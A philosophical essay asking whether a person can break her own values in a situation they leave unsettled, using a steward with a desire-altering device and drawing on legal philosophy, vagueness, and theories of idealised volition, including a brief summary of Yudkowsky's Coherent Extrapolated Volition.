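# Whether an agent can break its own values in a situation they do not settle

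## The puzzle, and what it means for values to give no verdict

Most people hold themselves to some set of values, rules and ideals. These are a person's own standards, whether or not they are correct. Applied to an act in a particular situation, they normally give a verdict that the act is required, permitted or forbidden. A person commits a violation when she does what her own standards forbid. An observer can agree that a vegetarian who eats a steak commits a violation, and that a cattle farmer who eats the same steak does not, without having any opinion on whether eating meat is wrong.

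People learn their standards from familiar cases, and those standards sometimes give no verdict on an unfamiliar one. Such a situation is a gap in the standards. Whether a person in a gap can still act wrongly by her own standards is a question for ethics and for metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true), and answers draw on legal philosophy, decision theory and the study of vague words. The question also matters in practice, for example when a decent person gains a kind of power nobody has held before and behaves badly. Her values may have contained no verdict on how to use that power, in which case it is not obvious that she betrayed them, though that is the natural explanation.

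Suppose a ruler governs a province of river valleys by two standards. She acts only with the consent of those affected, and she aims to leave them better off. For twenty years she has asked before building anything, and the valley people have often refused. Then she acquires a device that changes what people want. If a village refuses a dam, she can use the device overnight, and by morning the villagers will want the dam and sincerely agree to it. Does she then have their consent? She learned the word "consent" in a world where the asker could argue and plead but could not manufacture the answer. Every sincere yes in that world was also one the asker had not manufactured, so nothing she learned settled whether she cared about the yes being sincere or about not having manufactured it.

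### Three claims that cannot all be true

Suppose that the steward uses the device, gets her yes and builds the dam. Three claims about cases like hers are each plausible:

1. An act is wrong by an agent's own standards only if those standards condemn it.
2. In some new situations, such as the steward's, the agent's standards give no determinate verdict.
3. Some agents in those situations do act wrongly by their own standards.

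Claim (1) is close to a definition. Claim (2) rests on examples discussed below. Claim (3) rests on a reaction many people will have to the dam case, which is that the steward has let down something she herself stood for, not merely offended onlookers.

Any two of the claims exclude the third. By (2), the steward's standards reach no verdict on the dam, so they do not condemn it. By (1), an act is wrong by her standards only if they condemn it. Building the dam is therefore not wrong by her standards, which contradicts (3). The argument depends on taking "condemn" to mean "determinately condemn". If it is unsettled whether her standards condemn the dam, they do not condemn it in the sense that (1) requires.

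There are five main ways to resolve the puzzle. The first is to deny (3) and hold that there is no violation without a verdict, so the unease about the dam comes from standards other than the steward's. The second is to deny (2) and hold that her values do contain an answer, which she has yet to work out. The third is to qualify (2) and hold that values that don't settle a situation as a whole can still rule out particular acts in it. The fourth is to qualify (1) and hold that an agent can break a standard about how to choose even when her other standards give no verdict and condemn nothing she does. The fifth is to deny (1) and hold that a person can betray an ideal even when none of the rules that once expressed it still applies.

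No published work seems to pose the puzzle in exactly this form. The closest is *Indeterminate Oughts*, by the philosopher J. Robert G. Williams, which asks what advice to give an agent when it is indeterminate what she morally ought to do. Williams writes about morality rather than an agent's private code, but people write their private codes in the same words as their moral theories, and much of what he finds about the sources of indeterminacy carries over.

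### Four ways for a verdict to go missing

In the simplest case, no rule covers the situation. For example, some flatmates have agreed on rent, cleaning and overnight guests. A supermarket then draws their address in a raffle and delivers a hamper containing wine to "the household". Their agreement has no rule about who gets the wine, even though its wording is clear and its principles don't conflict.

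Sometimes a rule covers the subject but contains a vague term. Williams gives the example of a promise to one's family not to work at the weekend. It is unclear whether reading a single message on Sunday night about Monday's meeting counts as work. He points out that promises, contracts and laws can turn an unclear word in any sentence into an unclear obligation. Even someone whose basic principles were perfectly precise would acquire gaps by making promises in ordinary language. Vagueness can also arise without a promise. Telling one small lie a year is compatible with being honest and lying every hour is not, yet no single extra lie seems to make a person dishonest. Philosophers call such a series a sorites. Williams takes series of this kind as good evidence that "permissible" itself has borderline cases, though he concedes that they do not show which part of morality the vagueness comes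 from.

In other cases two values conflict and nothing ranks them. Williams's driver has a bag of goods to give away and can turn left, to a charity for the homeless, or right, to one that supports the arts. He may know exactly how much good each gift would do in its own terms, but he has no rate of exchange between a night's shelter and a child's painting lessons. Williams, following the philosopher John Broome, holds that there is no fact about what the rate is. Ruth Chang, another philosopher, agrees that such choices are puzzling but denies that indeterminacy explains why.

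The remaining source, and the least familiar, is that the features a value relies on can stop occurring together. Suppose a family has a rule that the children come home before dark, and then moves to the far north of Norway, where the midsummer sun does not set. It is plainly light at midnight, so the problem is not that "dark" is vague. The rule worked because darkness used to arrive at about the hour when the children tired and the streets emptied, and in the new place it doesn't. *Reward splintering for AI design* argues more generally that most descriptive labels, such as "happiness", stand for collections of features that usually occur together, and that a label applies less well when they no longer do. A value stated with such a label can fail along with it. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) discuss this in *Concept Extrapolation* as value splintering, a term from the AI safety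 researcher Stuart Armstrong. Political loyalties can fail in the same way. In *“Generalised” models*, Armstrong gives the example of a Croatian in the 1980s who is both a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. Within about ten years, Croatia had left Yugoslavia and the ruling communist party had dissolved, and loyalties that one person could once easily hold together now called for opposite things.

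The steward's trouble is mainly of this last sort. "Consent" combined a sincere yes with an answer the asker had not manufactured, and the device separates them. But the other sources contribute too. If the dam would save the village from floods and the villagers still refuse it, her two standards conflict, and she may never have ranked them. One could also construct a sorites from ways of getting a yes, starting with a fair argument and moving through a stirring speech and a well-timed feast to the device.

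An unsettled word does not always leave the verdict unsettled. Williams notes that a rule against breaking promises might include a rider that cancels it in borderline cases, and then the agent knows the rule does not bind her. Even small differences in wording can change the verdict. Derek Parfit suggested that some normative questions have no answer, much as it may be neither true that a man with thinning hair is bald nor true that he is not. Suppose the same holds for whether the villagers consented. The steward's standard forbids the dam if it is to act only where it is true that people consented, but not if it is never to act where it is true that they did not consent. Williams draws the parallel distinction for promises, and observes that such formulations amount to one rule in ordinary logic, where every statement is true or false. Twenty years of clear cases therefore could never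 have shown which version the steward held, so it is unsettled what her standard is.

### Indeterminacy and ignorance

Not knowing a verdict is different from there being no verdict. Williams illustrates the difference with two cases. In the first, you may have promised to vote for Mary in an election for party president, and you have since learned that Fred's policies are much better. You are fairly sure you promised, but the conversation took place some time ago at a raucous party, and your memory of it is unreliable. In the second, you remember every word, but the words were ambiguous and you were on the borderline of being too drunk to make a binding promise. You know all the underlying facts, and they do not settle whether you made a promise.

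A recording of the party would help in the first case, but in the second it would only repeat what you already remember. Williams adds that in the second case, once you know there is no fact to find, it seems odd to wonder whether you promised, to look for evidence, or to hope that you didn't. By this test the steward resembles the second voter. She knows exactly what the device does to the villagers, and she could not learn from a better manual whether the result is consent.

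A person may hesitate partly because they lack facts and partly because their values don't settle the case. In Armstrong's *Beyond the human training distribution*, an AI chief executive is manipulative but does nothing illegal, and the story also involves teddies grown from human brain tissue. Armstrong says he could decide for or against the AI's actions and would want to know more first. Some of what he wants to know is factual, such as whether the teddies can suffer. He is also unsure whether the value shareholders get from the arrangement can be compared with the stock price at all, and it is much less clear that more facts would help with that.

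Some philosophers deny that there are any cases of the second kind. Epistemicists, most famously Timothy Williamson, hold that every vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. One particular grain turns a non-heap into a heap, and one particular sip makes a drinker unable to promise. The boundary depends on how a whole community uses the word, and slightly different usage would have put it elsewhere. Even a correct guess about where it lies could therefore easily have been wrong, so it is not knowledge. If Williamson is right, the borderline promise is a case of ignorance, and claim (2) loses every example that depends on a vague word, though it would keep the flatmates' hamper, which does not depend on one.

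Williams raises two difficulties for this. One comes from Chang's work on hard choices. Suppose the driver is merely uncertain which charity is better and may reasonably choose either. If his uncertainty takes the form of precise probabilities, the two gifts must have equal expected value, so adding a penny to the arts gift should make it the better choice. But someone torn between the charities is still torn after the penny is added. This argument is persuasive, but only against those who model uncertainty with precise probabilities, and Williams himself describes alternatives, such as representing a person's confidence by a range of values.

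The other difficulty concerns the word "permissible" and comes from a thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons. They imagine a planet like Earth where people use "permissible" in line with Kant's categorical imperative, while people on Earth use it according to the consequences of acts. A visitor from Earth would think that the inhabitants disagreed with her about what is permissible, not that they meant something else by the word. The meaning of "permissible" therefore seems to stay fixed through large changes in usage, whereas Williamson needs it to shift with tiny ones. This is a serious objection to epistemicism about morality. It has less force for a person's own standards, because the steward's standard contains the word "consent", and the thought experiment does not show that the meaning of "consent" is equally stable. An epistemicist could accept the objection and still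 maintain that the device falls on one definite side of a line that the steward cannot find.

### Violations and their neighbours

An act can be wrong by everyone else's standards without violating the agent's own. *Moral Mistakes* (Gimbel 2025) begins a catalogue of moral errors with acts that the agent wrongly believed to be permissible. This puzzle requires dividing those acts into two kinds. A father who sees nothing wrong in reading his daughter's diary, and whose standards contain nothing against it, is mistaken only by other people's standards. But if a father prizes privacy and reads the diary because it has not occurred to him that a diary is private, he has violated his own standards without noticing. Claim (3) is about agents like the second father, and it does not require them to know that they are violating their standards.

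Violating a standard is also different from deserving blame. Goodrich, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, defends the moderate view that people can be culpable to some degree for wrongs they commit unwittingly, because they are culpable for an earlier "benighting" act that left them ignorant. Critics reply that nobody has properly explained how the blame passes from the earlier act to the later one. Both sides assume that the later act was wrong and disagree only about how far the agent is to blame for it. Likewise, the steward might have violated her standards but have an excellent excuse, or she might have violated nothing but still deserve blame for accepting the device without a thought.

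Weakness of will is the related failing most easily mistaken for breaking one's values where they give no verdict. Philosophers have mostly used the term for individual actions performed against the agent's better judgment, also known as akratic actions (Stroud and Svirsky 2019, *Notes to Weakness of Will*). The stock example is a smoker who lights up even though she judges that she should not. Some have doubted that this ever happens, including R. M. Hare, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, thought it impossible to do one thing while holding, genuinely and in the fullest sense, that one ought to do another. Weakness of will in this sense requires a judgment to act against. If the steward's standards give no verdict on the device, and she has formed no judgment of her own about it, she cannot be weak-willed in using it.

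*Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007) compares the traditional view with a rival account from Richard Holton, who argued that the central cases of weakness of will are failures to act on one's intentions. He counted only those changes of intention that the person should not have made. Holton offered this partly as an account of what ordinary people mean by the phrase, though Stroud and Svirsky note that he later became less sure of that. On his account, a person can be weak-willed even when her values give no verdict. Suppose that on the day the device arrived the steward resolved never to use it on anyone, and that by spring, with the dam unbuilt, she has dropped the resolution for no good reason. She is then weak-willed in Holton's sense even if her standards never settled whether the device was forbidden, because she could make the resolution without a verdict.

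## The view that without a verdict there is no violation

The simplest solution to the puzzle is to give up claim (3) and accept that the steward did not break her standards by using the device, because nothing in them condemned it.

On this view, an agent can violate a standard only if it applies to what she did, just as she can break a promise only if she made it. If the steward's standard about consent does not reach a manufactured yes, her accuser has to extend it himself before he can convict her of breaking it. And if the lack of a verdict on the dam could make building it a violation, it could equally make leaving it unbuilt a violation, so she would break her standards whatever she did. Standards are also supposed to guide the person who holds them. The father who prizes privacy and reads his daughter's diary could have found his mistake by thinking about what a diary is, but the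 steward had no comparable mistake to find.

Lawyers treat judges in roughly this way. Reyes Molina, in *Judicial Discretion as a Result of Systemic Indeterminacy*, defines judicial discretion as a choice from a closed list of alternatives, none of which prevails over the others. The losing party may think such a choice unwise, but has no ground for saying that the judge broke the law. The parallel with the steward is imperfect because, as Reyes Molina points out, judges typically work under the non-liquet rule, which obliges them to decide every case even if no legal rule governs it. Nobody obliged the steward to do anything about the dam. She could have left the valley as it was, so she cannot say that she had to choose, but it doesn't follow that her choice violated her standards.

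### Mapping cases to verdicts

The Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin precisely defined a missing verdict in *Normative Systems* (1971). Their method starts with a question about an action and a list of properties that may matter to the answer. Each property is either present or absent, so *n* independent properties give 2ⁿ combinations, each of which is a case. One then works out which verdict follows from the norms in each case, and a case with no verdict is a gap.

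Navarro and Rodríguez (2014), in *Legal Indeterminacy*, describe Alchourrón and Bulygin's example of someone who holds land she obtained from a person who did not own it. The question is when she must return it to the owner and when, if ever, she may keep it. The answer always depends on the legal system, so the same case could be a gap in one country's law and clearly settled in another's.

The steward wants to know whether she may build the dam. Suppose the answer depends on whether the villagers agree to it and whether she caused their agreement or refusal. That gives four cases.

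| | The villagers agree | The villagers refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The steward did not cause their attitude | Building is permitted | Building is forbidden |
| The steward caused their attitude | No verdict | Building is forbidden |

All the cases in her twenty years of experience fall in the top row. Her current case is in the bottom left, which is the gap. For the bottom right, suppose she used the device to turn the villagers against a dam, perhaps to save money, and then decided she wanted to build it after all. The device is just as new here, but her standard requires a yes and there isn't one, so she may not build. A situation can therefore be entirely new to an agent without being a gap in her standards. This entry depends on exactly what her standard requires. If she had committed only to never overriding a refusal, the entry would be blank too, because it would be unclear whether a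 refusal she had produced was the villagers' own.

The top left also needs a qualification, because Alchourrón and Bulygin count a case as fully solved only if the norms settle the status of both doing the act and not doing it. If we know only that the steward may build the dam, we still don't know whether she may leave it unbuilt, since her aim of making people better off might require her to build it. Navarro (2024), in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*, follows them in calling this partial indeterminacy.

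A more serious difficulty is that the result depends on which properties are listed. Suppose the only one is whether the villagers agree. Both possible cases then have verdicts, and the manufactured yes counts as agreement, so the steward may build. A critic could object only that the list omits a property that ought to matter, which Alchourrón and Bulygin call an axiological gap. If the only property is instead whether the villagers consent, both cases still have verdicts, but nothing settles which case the steward is in, because "consent" is indeterminate. Alchourrón and Bulygin call this a gap of recognition and distinguish it from a gap in the norms themselves.

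We cannot use the model to determine which list is the steward's, because her past leaves that unsettled too. This limits its use as a test for gaps, but it does little to weaken the view that she committed no violation, because her standards do not determinately forbid the dam on any of these lists.

### Whether what is not forbidden is permitted

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished two kinds of permission. An act is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it, and strongly permitted if some rule allows it. Someone who moves from "my principles don't forbid it" to "my principles allow it" treats weak permission as strong. Suppose a host tells a guest to take anything he likes from the fridge and never mentions the piano. Eating the cheese is strongly permitted, and playing the piano is only weakly permitted. If another guest objects, he can cite the host's words to defend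 eating the cheese, but for playing the piano he can say only that nobody told him not to. Verenich explains in *The Gaps in Legal Systems* that strong permission involves an authority that has considered the act and decided to permit it. The steward never considered the device, so she had at most a weak permission to use it.

Many lawyers have held that the law has no gaps, because whatever it does not forbid is permitted. If this "closure rule" also applied to private standards, the blank entry in the steward's table would count as permission.

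Whether the rule that everything not forbidden is permitted can settle such a case depends on the kind of permission. If "permitted" means weakly permitted, the rule amounts to "what is not forbidden is not forbidden". That is a truth of logic and holds in every system of norms, but it cannot resolve anything. The agreement between the flatmates who won a hamper does not forbid Ana or Ben to take the wine, so the rule permits both to take it, and they still don't know who gets it. If "permitted" means strongly permitted, the rule means that every act that no norm forbids is allowed by some norm. That would help, but it is not a truth of logic, because such a norm exists only if somebody has adopted it. Argentina has adopted one. Navarro cites Article 19 of its constitution as a rule that expressly permits everything the law does not prohibit. Verenich calls legal systems closed if they endorse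 the rule and open if they do not.

Alchourrón and Bulygin concluded that the maxim cannot show that every legal system must be complete. Barca (2020), in *Mind the (legal) gap. Completezza e chiusura dei sistemi normativi*, accepts their proof but reports that Juan Ruiz Manero and Juan Carlos Bayón have since argued that the maxim, suitably reinterpreted, expresses a true and widely shared belief. Even if they are right about the law, a belief that lawyers share would not automatically be part of the steward's private code.

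Instead of the permissive rule, the official might have adopted a cautious one, that she may use only powers someone has granted her. Under that rule, whatever is not permitted is forbidden, so her standards do cover the device, and using it is a straightforward violation. Neither rule is logically required, and someone might hold neither. So before excusing a ruler because her standards did not cover what she did, one has to check that she had no general standard of this kind.

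### Raz's argument that silence leaves no gap

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought the closure rule could do more than this. In "Legal Reasons, Sources and Gaps" (1979) he accepted that the law has gaps where its terms are vague or its requirements conflict. He denied that it can have gaps where it is simply silent. Navarro sets out the argument in symbols. Let R*p* mean that there is a conclusive reason to do *p*, one that settles what must be done, and let L mean "according to the law". The law gives a complete answer about *p* if either LR*p* or L¬R*p* is true. A gap through silence would be a case where neither is:

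¬LR*p* ∧ ¬L¬R*p*

Raz held, however, that if the law provides no conclusive reason to do *p*, then according to the law there is no conclusive reason to do *p*. In other words, ¬LR*p* is equivalent to L¬R*p*. Replacing L¬R*p* with ¬LR*p* in the formula above gives ¬LR*p* ∧ LR*p*, a contradiction, so there are no gaps of this kind.

Navarro objects that the equivalence rules out gaps by definition. He also argues that it does not by itself support Raz's inference that a judge should find against a party who claims a service from another without a legal right to it. Navarro says a duty to dismiss such claims would need a source of its own. Criminal law usually has one, the principle that there is no crime without a law. Civil law often does not, and Navarro quotes Arend Soeteman's remark that nobody need assume that a civil judge must refuse compensation for every wrong the law had not specifically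 forbidden in advance.

Navarro is right about judges, but Raz's equivalence is more plausible for a person consulting her own standards. She wants to know whether anything rules the act out, not what some authority has enacted. Once she has established that nothing rules it out, it seems settled that she may do it. But "she may" adds only that she found no objection. That is enough to support the claim that she committed no violation, but it falls well short of showing that her values favoured the act.

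Raz's argument covers silence, but the steward's trouble is closer to vagueness, where he agreed that there are gaps. Nothing in the flatmates' agreement forbids anyone to drink the wine, so drinking it is weakly permitted and breaks no rule. In the steward's case, it is unsettled whether her rule about consent forbids the dam, so it must also be unsettled whether building it is even weakly permitted. The conclusion that she committed no violation therefore depends on the puzzle's assumption that only determinate condemnation counts. An opponent can reject that assumption and say that it is indeterminate whether she committed a violation.

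I think defenders can accept that, because no fact supports the accusation that she betrayed her standards. But if she claims to have kept to them, no fact supports that either.

Raz also named a third source of gaps, which would extend the view to many more cases. According to *Raz on Gaps*, the surprising part of his theory is that it committed him to saying that judges have discretion whenever the law appeals to moral considerations. English law can refuse to enforce an immoral contract, yet English lawyers know that many contracts are conclusively binding. The same doubt applies to private codes, since most people's standards use words like "fair" and "decent". If every such word created a gap, hardly anyone could violate her own standards, and a man who cheats a blind customer could say that his commitment to fairness gave no verdict. Defenders of the view should reject this source of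 gaps and accept that a moral word can have clear applications.

### From belief to action

A more general argument for the view might start from a thesis about belief. Williams's 2012 paper *Indeterminacy and normative silence* is about why people react differently to different questions that philosophers call indeterminate. If it is indeterminate whether a spinning coin will land heads, half-confidence seems right. If it is indeterminate whether *The Turn of the Screw* is a ghost story or a story about delusions, readers seem free to take it either way. *The Italian Job* ends with a vehicle balanced on the edge of a cliff, and the audience is supposed to wonder what happens next. No single rule about what to believe fits all three cases.

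Williams's explanation is that indeterminacy does not itself require any particular response. He assumes that unsettled language has several precise readings, each consistent with what is already settled. One should believe a claim that is true on every reading and reject a claim that is false on every reading. If it is true on some and false on others, no general norm connecting belief with truth makes any attitude to it right or wrong. Williams suggests that even God could believe it or not as he liked. The different reactions come from local conventions that people have adopted for fiction, coins and so on. He stresses that this theory is complete and that there is no further general norm to find.

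On this account, the steward violates no general norm by believing that the villagers consented, or by believing that they didn't. She may still violate one by building the dam, because Williams's thesis is only about belief, and her standard requires the villagers' consent, not a blameless belief that they gave it. Similarly, a surgeon who operates because a colleague convincingly forged the patient's signature blamelessly believes that the patient consented, but still operates without consent.

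An analogy with belief supports the view better than this inference does. One norm of belief is to accept truths and reject falsehoods, and it does not cover indeterminate claims. Similarly, one might say, a norm of action is to do what one's standards require and avoid what they forbid, and it does not cover building the dam. The analogy is good up to a point, but other norms may still apply where this one does not. Williams himself makes this point with an example about action. There may be no moral norm about whether to walk or cycle to work, but if you prefer cycling, it may still be the thing to do. The steward may likewise have a habit of asking again when an answer seems doubtful, or officials in her province may by long convention count doubtful consent as refusal. If she accepts the convention, it is one of her own standards and she can violate it. She also has to choose in a way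 that believers do not. She can suspend judgment about whether the villagers consented, but by the end of the season she will either have built the dam or not. Williams discusses such choices in separate work.

The thesis is also contested as an account of belief. In 2013 the philosopher Matti Eklund replied that it can be read in two ways, neither of which helps Williams. On the first reading, it is hard to tell apart from a view Williams rejects, that "indeterminacy" is a label for several different phenomena. If coins, novels and vague words have different rules, and local conventions alone set those rules, it is unclear what the single phenomenon contributes. On the second reading, the thesis is radical, but Williams's arguments don't adequately support it. The variety of people's reactions is some evidence that no one norm governs them all, but we would expect the same variety if several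 different norms did.

Either way, the thesis gives a defender of the steward little help. If there are several phenomena with norms of their own, she has to show that no such norm applies to doubtful consent. If the thesis is the radical one, she relies on a poorly supported claim about belief and extends it to action. The case for the view is better if it drops the thesis and rests on the simpler point that an accuser must be able to say which standard the steward broke.

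### What can still be held against a tyrant

Suppose the steward then uses the device on every village in the province, for whatever she wants. The obvious objection is that the view excuses her, as it excuses anyone in a new enough situation. The more unprecedented an abuse of power is, the less likely the ruler's standards are to have covered it, so the view most readily excuses the most unprecedented abuses, which seems perverse. She could exploit this by paying engineers to find ways of getting agreement that her principles had never addressed. And since every situation is new in some respect, as Wittgenstein's discussion of rules illustrates, it is unclear where the excuses would stop.

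Part of the complaint rests on confusing newness with the absence of a verdict. If the steward had used an entirely new weapon to kill the villagers who refused, her standards would clearly have forbidden it. A ruler who wants to be excused has to show that her standards left the act open. They may settle it even when the device is involved, as the bottom right of the table shows.

The main reply is that others can criticise an agent by standards she does not hold. A man who has never objected to murder violates none of his own standards when he kills someone, but nobody regards this as a defence. The villagers can say that the steward wronged them, and an outsider can say that she became a tyrant, without showing that she violated her own values. If some moral standards are correct regardless of what anyone accepts, her act may also be wrong by those standards.

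The steward can also condemn herself later if, a year on, she has seen what the device did to people, adopts a standard against manufacturing anyone's answer, and judges by it that she acted terribly. Lawyers distrust retroactive criminal laws, largely because it is unfair to punish people under rules they had no chance to follow. That worry has little force when someone regrets her own past conduct. If she then uses the device again, she violates her own standards, and her earlier innocence does not excuse her.

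This reply answers the charge that the view excuses tyrants, but the view still has a drawback. A ruler who is unmoved when told that she is breaking someone else's principles may be moved when told that she is breaking her own, because she already accepts them. If the view is right, her critics lose that argument when new powers put her in situations her principles do not settle, which is also when they may have few other ways to restrain her. This is a reason to wish the view were false, but it is not evidence against it.

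A better reason for doubt comes from the reactions of people who shared the steward's standards. A deputy who learned the same rules from the same twenty years of cases might hear about the dam and say, "That isn't what we stood for." Defenders of the view would have to say that he is mistaken, that he held a standard the steward lacked, or that he has just formed a new standard and taken it for an old one. Any of these is possible, but if many people with the same training reacted as he did, without consulting each other, it would be harder to believe that their shared standards had left the question open.

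## The view that the values do hold an answer, which the agent has yet to find

The deputy who says "That isn't what we stood for" may be right about the standards he shared with the steward. On this view, claim (2) is false in the steward's case, because her standards did forbid the dam and she failed to work that out. She resembles the father who prized privacy and read his daughter's diary, but she would have needed more than the moment's thought that would have shown him his mistake.

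People sometimes discover what their values imply. A teacher who would never penalise a pupil for being ill may suddenly see that her prize for perfect attendance does that. She learns no new fact about the prize, and she would say she had found something out about her standards, not changed them. But her rule plainly covers the prize once she considers the two together, whereas "consent" does not plainly cover or exclude a yes that the device produced. Anyone who thinks the steward's standards contain an answer has to explain what makes it the answer when she has never thought of it.

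### Interpreting the whole record

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that rules sometimes fail to settle a case. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart held that a judge has discretion about the toy car. She may reason well or badly, but she is making law, not finding it. His explanation, which also fits the steward closely, is that the people who made the rule wanted a quiet park and were thinking of cars. They never had to weigh quiet against children's enjoyment of their toys, so their aim was as unsettled as their word "vehicle". Whoever decides the case makes the aim more definite.

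Ronald Dworkin replied that judges have more than rules to go on. One of his examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case in which a young man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under his will. The statute on wills contained no exception for murderers, but the court denied him the inheritance on the principle that nobody may profit from his own wrong. Dworkin thought the court was applying the law, although no legislature had enacted the principle. He imagined a judge called Hercules, with unlimited time and ability, who looks for the reading of the whole legal record that fits past decisions well enough and best justifies them. That reading supplies a right answer even when lawyers disagree about what it is. Dworkin conceded that two readings could tie, but thought ties would be very rare in a modern legal system because it contains so much material.

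Hercules could study the steward's record in the same way. Fit alone would not decide between the two readings of "consent", so he would ask why she consulted the villages at all, and why she went home when they refused. She may have wanted to learn whether a plan suited people who knew the valley better than she did. The device would defeat that purpose, because she would learn nothing from a yes she had manufactured except that she wanted a dam. Or she may have wanted to leave decisions about the valley to the people who lived there, and the device would defeat that purpose too, because it leaves the decision with her. The device serves her purpose only if she asked in order to spare people from living beside something they hated. That explanation fits her record less well. People usually get used to a new bridge within a year or two, so a steward who worried only about resentment would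 have overruled more villages than she did.

This is a good argument that the steward violated her standards, and it does not depend on giving her a rule she never held. Its weakness is that her record is so small. By Dworkin's own reasoning, ties should be more common in a few decades of building disputes than in a national legal system. Even a case that looks decisive may not help. Suppose a village once agreed to a bridge after her clerk hinted that the grain store might otherwise stay shut, and she tore up the agreement when she heard. She may have objected because the clerk had extracted the yes or because the villagers did not mean it. (Saul Kripke's sceptical argument, which questions whether any finite record settles a new case, would make this difficulty universal.)

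It is also unclear what "best justification" means for a private code. Dworkin believed that morality has right answers too, so he could choose the morally best reading. But suppose a smuggler's code forbids betraying a partner. The morally best reading might make an exception for a partner who is about to kill a witness. The smuggler may never have accepted such an exception, in which case he breaks his code by going to the police, even though doing so is admirable. An interpreter of the steward's own standards has to rank their possible purposes by what the steward cares about. The interpreter can reach a verdict if she cares more about leaving decisions with the villagers than about sparing them distress, but not if she has never ranked the two.

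### Asking a better-informed self

Another way to look for the answer is to ask what the agent would want if she knew more and thought better. This approach is attractive because the answer still comes from her. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, finds it appealing that a person's good should depend on something in herself, because that makes it less mysterious why she should care about it. The same reasoning applies to standards, since a verdict the steward would reach herself is more plausibly hers than one from an outsider.

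In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has full knowledge of Lonnie's body and circumstances and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), required the ideal agent to be consistent as well as informed. She has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, and she deliberates correctly, which includes looking for general desires that make sense of her particular ones and giving up those that do not fit. Smith used an example of Gary Watson's to explain why one should ask for the ideal agent's advice rather than copy her. A squash player has just lost humiliatingly and wants to hit his opponent in the face with his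 racket. A perfectly rational version of him would walk over and shake hands. The actual player should stay where he is, because if he gets that close he will swing. Similarly, a wiser steward might trust herself to use the device on one flood-prone village and then destroy it, but advise the actual steward never to switch it on.

The most ambitious version comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed it as the starting aim for a superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but his "volition" is for box B. To find someone's volition on harder questions, Yudkowsky imagines that the person:

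- knows more;
- thinks faster;
- is more the person he wishes he were;
- has grown up further in the company of other people.

Fred's wish to be a different person matters when he decides to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and somebody must stop him, but he hates Steve and has made up the reason. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own hatred. If he would be horrified by the plan once he hated Steve less, then on Yudkowsky's account killing Steve is not part of his volition. The procedure also determines which of his desires Fred wants counted before it determines what those desires recommend. For humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky keeps the wishes that cohere across many people after all these changes.

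His proposal is the best known for extrapolating people's values, and it does not assume that extrapolation will always give a clear answer. He used "spread" for cases where the extrapolated wishes are unpredictable, and "muddle" for cases where they contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if given one and complain if not. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. If there is too much spread and muddle, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

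For the steward, the procedure would be to give her the facts about the valley and about life after the device, remove the conflicts between her two standards, and ask the resulting person what she wants the actual steward to do. On this view, if the answer is "don't use it", the actual steward violated her standards by using it, even though she could not have given that answer at the time.

### What follows from the steward's own standpoint

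In *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008) and later papers, the philosopher Sharon Street argues, without using an imaginary adviser, that a judgement about what someone has reason to do is true if it follows from that person's own evaluative standpoint and the ordinary facts. That standpoint consists of all the person's judgements about what counts in favour of what. Some of what follows from it depends on what it means to value something. For example, someone who knows that the ferry is the only way across a river but sees no reason at all to take it is not really set on crossing, even if they claim to be.

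Unlike Smith, Street does not expect all fully rational agents to converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances. She accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula who valued torture above everything would have reason to torture people. This is hard to accept about morality, but it makes her theory a natural one for this puzzle, which is about agents' own standards, whether or not those standards are correct.

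Suppose the steward has always judged that a village's refusal must be able to stop her. The device removes any refusal overnight, so she may not use it on a village that has refused, even if she has never put the two thoughts together. She is then like the teacher with the attendance prize. But if she has made no such judgement, and nothing else she accepts commits her to it, then on Street's theory her values still do not settle what to do about the dam. The theory explains how she could have had an answer without knowing it, but it cannot guarantee that she had one.

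### A boundary that nobody can find

Epistemicists hold that there is always an answer, at least where the trouble comes from a vague word. If Timothy Williamson is right, "consent" has a sharp boundary and the device falls on one side of it. If it falls on the wrong side, the steward has violated her standard and the deputy's accusation is true, but neither of them can know this, however much they study or reflect. She could have avoided the mistake only by luck, or by staying well away from anything doubtful.

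An epistemicist could answer the objection that the meaning of "permissible" is too stable for Williamson's explanation by saying that a word's meaning can shift slightly with usage but never far. Williams replies that the thought experiment about the Kantian planet works just as well if the two planets differ only in how they treat borderline cases. A visitor would still think that the inhabitants disagreed with her about what is permissible, so even small differences in usage do not move the boundary.

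This is convincing for "permissible", though the boundary of "consent" could still shift. Williams also describes a theory he developed with Elizabeth Barnes, which treats indeterminacy as a basic feature of the world. It allows ordinary uncertainty about indeterminate matters without relying on words with unstable meanings. Ross Cameron and Barnes have applied it to the future, where people can sensibly be unsure whether floods will stop tomorrow's trains even though the matter may be unsettled. The theory would make the steward's doubts reasonable, but it would not help to deny claim (2), because the verdict on the dam would still be unsettled.

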